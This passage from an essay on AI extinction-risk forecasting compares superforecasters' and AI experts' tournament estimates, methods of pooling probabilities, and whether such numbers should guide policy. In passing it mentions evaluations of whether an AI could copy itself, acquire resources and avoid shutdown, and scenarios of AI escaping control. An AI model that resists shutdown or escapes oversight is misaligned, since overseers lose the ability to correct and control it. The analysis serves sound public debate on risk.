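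One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would give the sceptics evidence for what they had considered theoretical. If there were no such finding by 2030, the concerned group would be somewhat reassured, because the warning sign they expected would not have appeared despite years of progress. But on average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

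Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better questions were. A concerned participant whose estimate is 25% might see a one-in-five chance of good news that would lower it to 6.2%, and would otherwise raise it to 29.7%. A sceptic whose estimate is 1% might see a one-in-five chance of bad news that would raise it to 3.37%, and would otherwise lower it to 0.41%. Even if the concerned participant received the good news and the sceptic received the bad news, they would still disagree.

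Sceptics also cannot consistently expect their estimates to rise much. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.12% can therefore believe there is at most a 12% chance that their estimate will be 1% or more in 2030. If they thought this more likely, they would have to raise their estimate today.

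The two sides also differed in which developments would change their estimates. The concerned participants cared most about whether researchers would find ways to make AI reliably pursue its makers' intended goals, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI actually trying to gain power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI abilities and near-term economic effects, which dominate public debate about AI, would not have changed either side's estimate much. This helps explain how someone can badly mispredict AI's test scores and still see little reason to reconsider the risk of extinction.

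One of the most informative signs for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest that important new evidence had appeared, though it could also reflect a wish to fit in. Relying on peers is reasonable if at least some of them examine the evidence themselves, but if most are waiting for one another, a group's median can stay the same long after the evidence has changed.

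## How doubt about the forecaster changes a small estimate

Someone who thinks the superforecasters are the better guide still has to allow for the chance that they are wrong. When their estimate is very small, this allowance can add more to the final probability than the estimate does.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to make the allowance for scientific safety reports. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's own argument is sound, but among a billion arguments that look watertight, many will have hidden flaws. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

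P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Readers have to estimate the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of catastrophe if it is. If they put each at one in a thousand, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

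Flaws occur even in physics. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the analysis had mistakenly treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction if it had happened.

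### Blending the two groups' estimates

A one-in-a-thousand doubt about the superforecasters barely changes their estimate of 0.38%. Their 2030 estimate of 0.0001% is more sensitive to doubt. A reader who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the AI experts' estimate of 0.02% is correct should triple it.

For 2100 the doubt has to be larger, but there are grounds for a large one. If we apply Clancy's 3 in 4 trust in the superforecasters to AI and give the experts the remaining quarter, the blend is:

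0.75 × 0.38% + 0.25 × 3% = 1.035%, or about 1.04%

The experts' estimate gets a quarter of the weight but contributes almost three-quarters of the total. A reader who accepts these numbers thinks the correct figure is probably below 1%, but should act on a probability slightly above 1%. Similarly, an envelope with a 75% chance of holding $38 and a 25% chance of holding $300 probably holds less than $100, but is worth $103.50 on average.

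The table shows how much we must trust the superforecasters for the blended estimate to stay below 1%, depending on the risk if they are wrong (the alternative). The minimum odds that they are right equal (alternative − 1)/0.62, with the alternative in percent.

| Risk if the superforecasters are wrong | Trust needed | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 10% | 94% | 15 to 1 |
| 20% | 97% | 31 to 1 |

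The higher estimates are plausible. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that a quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction at 12% or more.

None of the records examined so far clearly justifies the trust needed. To reach even 76% confidence that the superforecasters are the better group, an outsider who starts at even odds would need a record that favours them by at least 3.2 to 1. The 38 resolved tournament questions give a ratio close to 1, and the questions on AI progress favour the experts. The superforecasters' older record on elections and prices could help if the skill transfers. If transfer would give them a 90% chance of being the better group, as assumed earlier, an outsider would reach 76% by putting the chance of transfer at about 66%. Even an outsider certain that the skill transfers would reach only 90%,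 short of the 94% threshold.

When the only alternative estimate is 3%, Clancy's 75% trust falls just short of the 76% needed to keep the blended estimate below 1%. Nobody can estimate trust precisely enough to distinguish 75% from 76%, so this blend can't settle whether the risk is above or below 1%.

### Whether doubt has to raise the figure

The superforecasters' estimate could also be too high. Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt raises the overall estimate. This is convincing for an estimate of one in a billion but weaker for 0.38%, because the true risk could be much lower. Even in the Brookhaven case, the corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake had not hidden a greater danger.

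Suppose we keep 75% of the weight on 0.38% but split the rest equally between 3% and practically zero. The weighted average is then 0.66%, still below 1%. For the average to reach 1%, the higher alternative would have to be about 5.7% instead of 3%.

Errors that are equally likely in both directions can still raise the average risk. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is equally likely to be five times too high or five times too low, the average is 0.99%. With an eightfold error, it is 1.54%. The average rises because the true risk can be at most 0.38 percentage points below the estimate but much further above it. An eightfold error on small risks would hardly show up in ordinary scores, so an outsider can't dismiss errors of this size.

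Another objection is that a superforecaster's number may already include this doubt. A safety report calculates a risk on the assumption that its model is right, whereas a forecaster is supposed to give a final judgement that includes every uncertainty, so adding more doubt could count it twice. This is a good reason not to apply the formula mechanically, but outsiders still have to judge how well the forecasters allowed for being wrong, and the superforecasters who put some extinction risks at exactly zero can't have done so for those risks.

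The alternative estimate also needs its own justification. Otherwise, anyone could inflate any risk by imagining a frightening figure and giving it a little weight. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil. They answer that dropping a pencil is no more dangerous than holding on to it, because there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world. The same answer can't be used to dismiss AI risk, because there are detailed arguments for how AI could kill everyone. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) likewise argues that worrying about AI doesn't mean letting a tiny probability dictate everything, because the probabilities people give for disaster are far from tiny.

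But if the superforecasters are wrong, the risk isn't necessarily the experts' 3%. Ord and colleagues similarly didn't know how likely the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was to cause a disaster if the argument for its safety was flawed, so they worked backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and one safety argument of this quality in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low.

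For AI extinction, with 10% doubt about the superforecasters, the average of the alternative estimates has to be below 6.6% for the blended estimate to stay under 1%. With 25% doubt it has to be below 2.9%, and with 50% doubt below 1.6%. Anyone who defends a figure under 1% needs a reason to accept one of these combinations.

More arguments can reduce the doubt, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. The collider's safety case gave several in sequence. One was that black holes would decay. Another, in case physicists were wrong about that, was that fast-growing black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Even several good arguments can't justify that much confidence, because the chance that they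 share a mistake is surely greater.

The sceptics argued that AIs may have no reason to harm anyone, that people would notice and respond to danger, and that some survivors would be very hard to reach. If each argument had an independent 30% chance of failing, all three would fail only 2.7% of the time. If the risk of extinction were 20% in that case and 0.38% otherwise, the overall risk would be about 0.91%. The arguments are probably not that independent, since an AI clever enough to escape notice would also be better at finding survivors. Still, this reasoning can support a low estimate without relying on anyone's forecasting record.

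### Averaging odds instead of probabilities

The 1.04% comes from averaging probabilities, a method called linear pooling. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes this and logarithmic pooling as by far the two most studied ways to combine forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, logarithmic pooling means taking the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.38% is odds of about 1 to 262, and 3% is about 1 to 32. With three times as much weight on the first, their geometric mean is about 1 to 155, or a probability of 0.64%.

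The same two forecasts and weights can therefore give a result above or below 1%, depending on the rule for combining them. Averaging odds instead of probabilities lowers the trust in the forecaster needed to stay below 1% from 76% to 53% when the alternative forecast is 3%, and from 94% to 71% when it is 10%.

Averaging probabilities is right when one source is correct and we don't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues this and points out that averaging log odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. One reader replied that we can rescale the answers to reach 100%, but then the estimate for an outcome depends on whether anybody asked about the others.

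Averaging odds makes more sense when each forecast reflects part of the evidence. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling*, two people start with the same beliefs about a coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in another 100. Simply averaging their beliefs about the coin's bias implies that it strongly favours either heads or tails. The geometric method implies a roughly fair coin, as if someone had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. This is the right direction but reflects only half the evidence, because the two people saw 200 tosses between them.

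The example gives less support to averaging odds for AI extinction than it may seem to. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that plain averaging gives the same probability that the next toss lands heads in this case. The tournament's medians are also probabilities of a single event, and nobody has collected the groups' full beliefs about the processes that might cause it.

Experience with ordinary forecasts favours the geometric method. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites studies in which the method performed very well on real data, though it says the choice of method should depend on the context and on how people will score the result. But good average scores are weak evidence that the method works well for estimates below 1%.

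The source of the weights is a better basis for choosing between averaging probabilities and averaging odds. Clancy's 3 in 4 is the chance that the superforecasters are right and the experts are wrong, so averaging probabilities is correct. Averaging odds to get 0.64% treats that number as the superforecasters' share of the evidence, which nobody has estimated. Someone who thinks both groups understand part of the problem could reasonably average odds, but would need to find the weights another way.

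Taking the geometric mean of the odds also lets a single forecaster overrule everyone else. If one person says 0%, the result is 0%, even if all the others say 10%. Anyone using this method on individual answers must first decide how to handle the superforecasters' zeros.

If the two groups had independent evidence, the right combined estimate might lie outside the range of their own estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who independently reach 25%. Their combined estimate should be 10% if both started at 50%, but 50% if both started at 10%. The same calculation on the tournament's medians gives about 0.01% if both groups started at 50%, and about 60% if both started at the 0.008% suggested by mammal extinctions. The groups debated the same arguments for months, so their evidence wasn't independent and neither figure is a sensible estimate. But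 the gap between them makes it hard to justify "extremizing", which means pushing a combined forecast further from 50%. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), extremizing has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. For AI extinction it would lower the figure, even if both groups had found reasons to raise their estimates from a much lower starting point.

### The trouble with averaging best guesses

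Both methods start from a single number for each group. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that analysts should instead ask each expert for a full range of possibilities and combine those ranges. Enormous errors are so common in experts' single best guesses that the average error may never approach a stable value, and adding experts makes the combined guess worse.

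Cooke (2025) reports in *Wisdom or Madness* that averages of experts' best guesses in 49 studies missed by about 1,472 times the true value. Combining the experts' ranges and taking the middle of the result reduced the average miss to 3.8 times the true value. Giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions from their own field reduced it to 2.2 times.

These experts were estimating quantities such as the volume of a volcanic eruption, where an answer can be wrong by almost any amount. A probability can't exceed 100%, so one absurd answer distorts the average less, but it can still dominate when the other answers are tiny. In a group of 88, the superforecaster who first gave a 21.9% chance of AI extinction by 2030 would alone raise the average to at least about 0.25%, which is about 2,500 times the final median. The tournament avoided this problem by using medians, but a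 median can also obscure the views of a well-informed minority.

Outsiders currently have to guess how uncertain a forecaster is, and Cooke's advice to ask for ranges would help. A superforecaster who says 0.38% might believe that a very good reasoner would say between 0.2% and 0.6%, or might think anything from one in a million to 5% is plausible. A range would show which, although people can also misjudge their own uncertainty. Cooke's weighting would also require test questions about AI. Cooke's panels used about 14 test questions on average, and the tournament's four closely linked AI questions are a poor substitute.

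### Whether the numbers should guide policy

If the choice of averaging method can move the estimate across 1%, governments might do better to ignore such estimates, as Narayanan and Kapoor think they should. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and someone who doubts the forecasters' estimate doesn't have to accept their good record as a reason. For example, a company told not to release an AI model openly would suffer a real loss because of a risk that nobody can demonstrate. If officials must use a number, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the superforecasters' estimate.

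Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then reduce to vague fears again.

Even an accurate estimate may not be enough to decide what to do. Harford recalls a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not consider whether people would want it in mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Similarly, a correct probability of AI extinction would not show whether the main danger was an AI escaping control or a person using AI to build a weapon. The Cosmos Institute essay adds that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. They can fund several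 approaches, choose cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and set thresholds for harms they can observe.

These are good reasons not to base a policy on one number alone, but weaker reasons for having no numbers, because people still have to decide what to do about a risk they refuse to estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials to support them. The managers still had to choose whether to launch. The paper argues that people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options.

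Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay pointed out that uncertainty applies to this advice too, and asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Calling a risk negligible is a rough estimate, and it is harder to check than a number.

Numbers also reveal disagreements that words can hide. *why forecasting fails decision makers* argues that discovering two people are 40 percentage points apart matters more in a meeting than being accurate to within a few points. Khan's remark is another example, because if she had said only that she was optimistic, her listeners might have assumed she thought the risk was tiny.

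Another use is to identify earlier events that would show who is closer to the truth. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether an estimate of a great disaster also implies a rate for smaller, more common ones, and comparing that rate with what happens. A forecaster who gives 0.38% for extinction should be able to say how often AI will cause a thousand deaths, and why so few of those accidents would grow into something worse. Narayanan and Kapoor object much less to forecasts of this kind, and they accept that a good record on AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting more of them.

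### When the difference matters

In one version of his study of faster science, Clancy leaves out extinction and counts only the other deaths from new biological dangers. To outweigh the benefits of science, these dangers would have to add about 0.15% a year to the death rate. The experts' estimate of the added deaths is about 20 times the superforecasters', but both are well below that level, so faster science is worthwhile whichever group is right. Once he includes extinction, the answer can depend on which group he trusts.

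The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose two measures would each remove a tenth of the risk of extinction by 2100. One is a testing programme that costs $80 billion, and the other is a long slowdown in AI development that costs $8 trillion. Suppose also that governments will pay $1 million for each expected life saved, and count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. All these figures except the population are invented.

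| Extinction risk | Value of removing a tenth | Testing programme | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $3.0 trillion | Worth the cost | Not worth the cost |
| 0.64% | $5.1 trillion | Worth the cost | Not worth the cost |
| 1.04% | $8.3 trillion | Worth the cost | Barely worth the cost |
| 3% | $24 trillion | Worth the cost | Worth the cost |

The testing programme is worthwhile at any risk above 0.01%, so governments could approve it without choosing between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. The slowdown is worthwhile only above 1%. At Clancy's weights, the decision on the slowdown would depend on whether officials averaged probabilities or odds, which is a good reason to look for a measure that is cheaper or easier to reverse.

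The stakes can matter as much as the probability. If governments valued humanity's future at ten times the lives of everyone now alive, the slowdown would break even at a probability of about 0.1% or less, and both groups' estimates would support it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this kind of reasoning because valuing the future highly enough can justify action at almost any probability.

Both calculations also assume that we know how much each measure would reduce the risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million expected lives. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth the same whether the risk starts at 0.38% or 3%. But it would probably be much harder to achieve if the superforecasters are right, because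 it would remove more than a quarter of a 0.38% risk and only a thirtieth of a 3% risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the danger. If they are right, the slowdown isn't worth its cost at any of the estimates in the table. Officials considering it would therefore need evidence about its effects as well as a better forecast of the risk.
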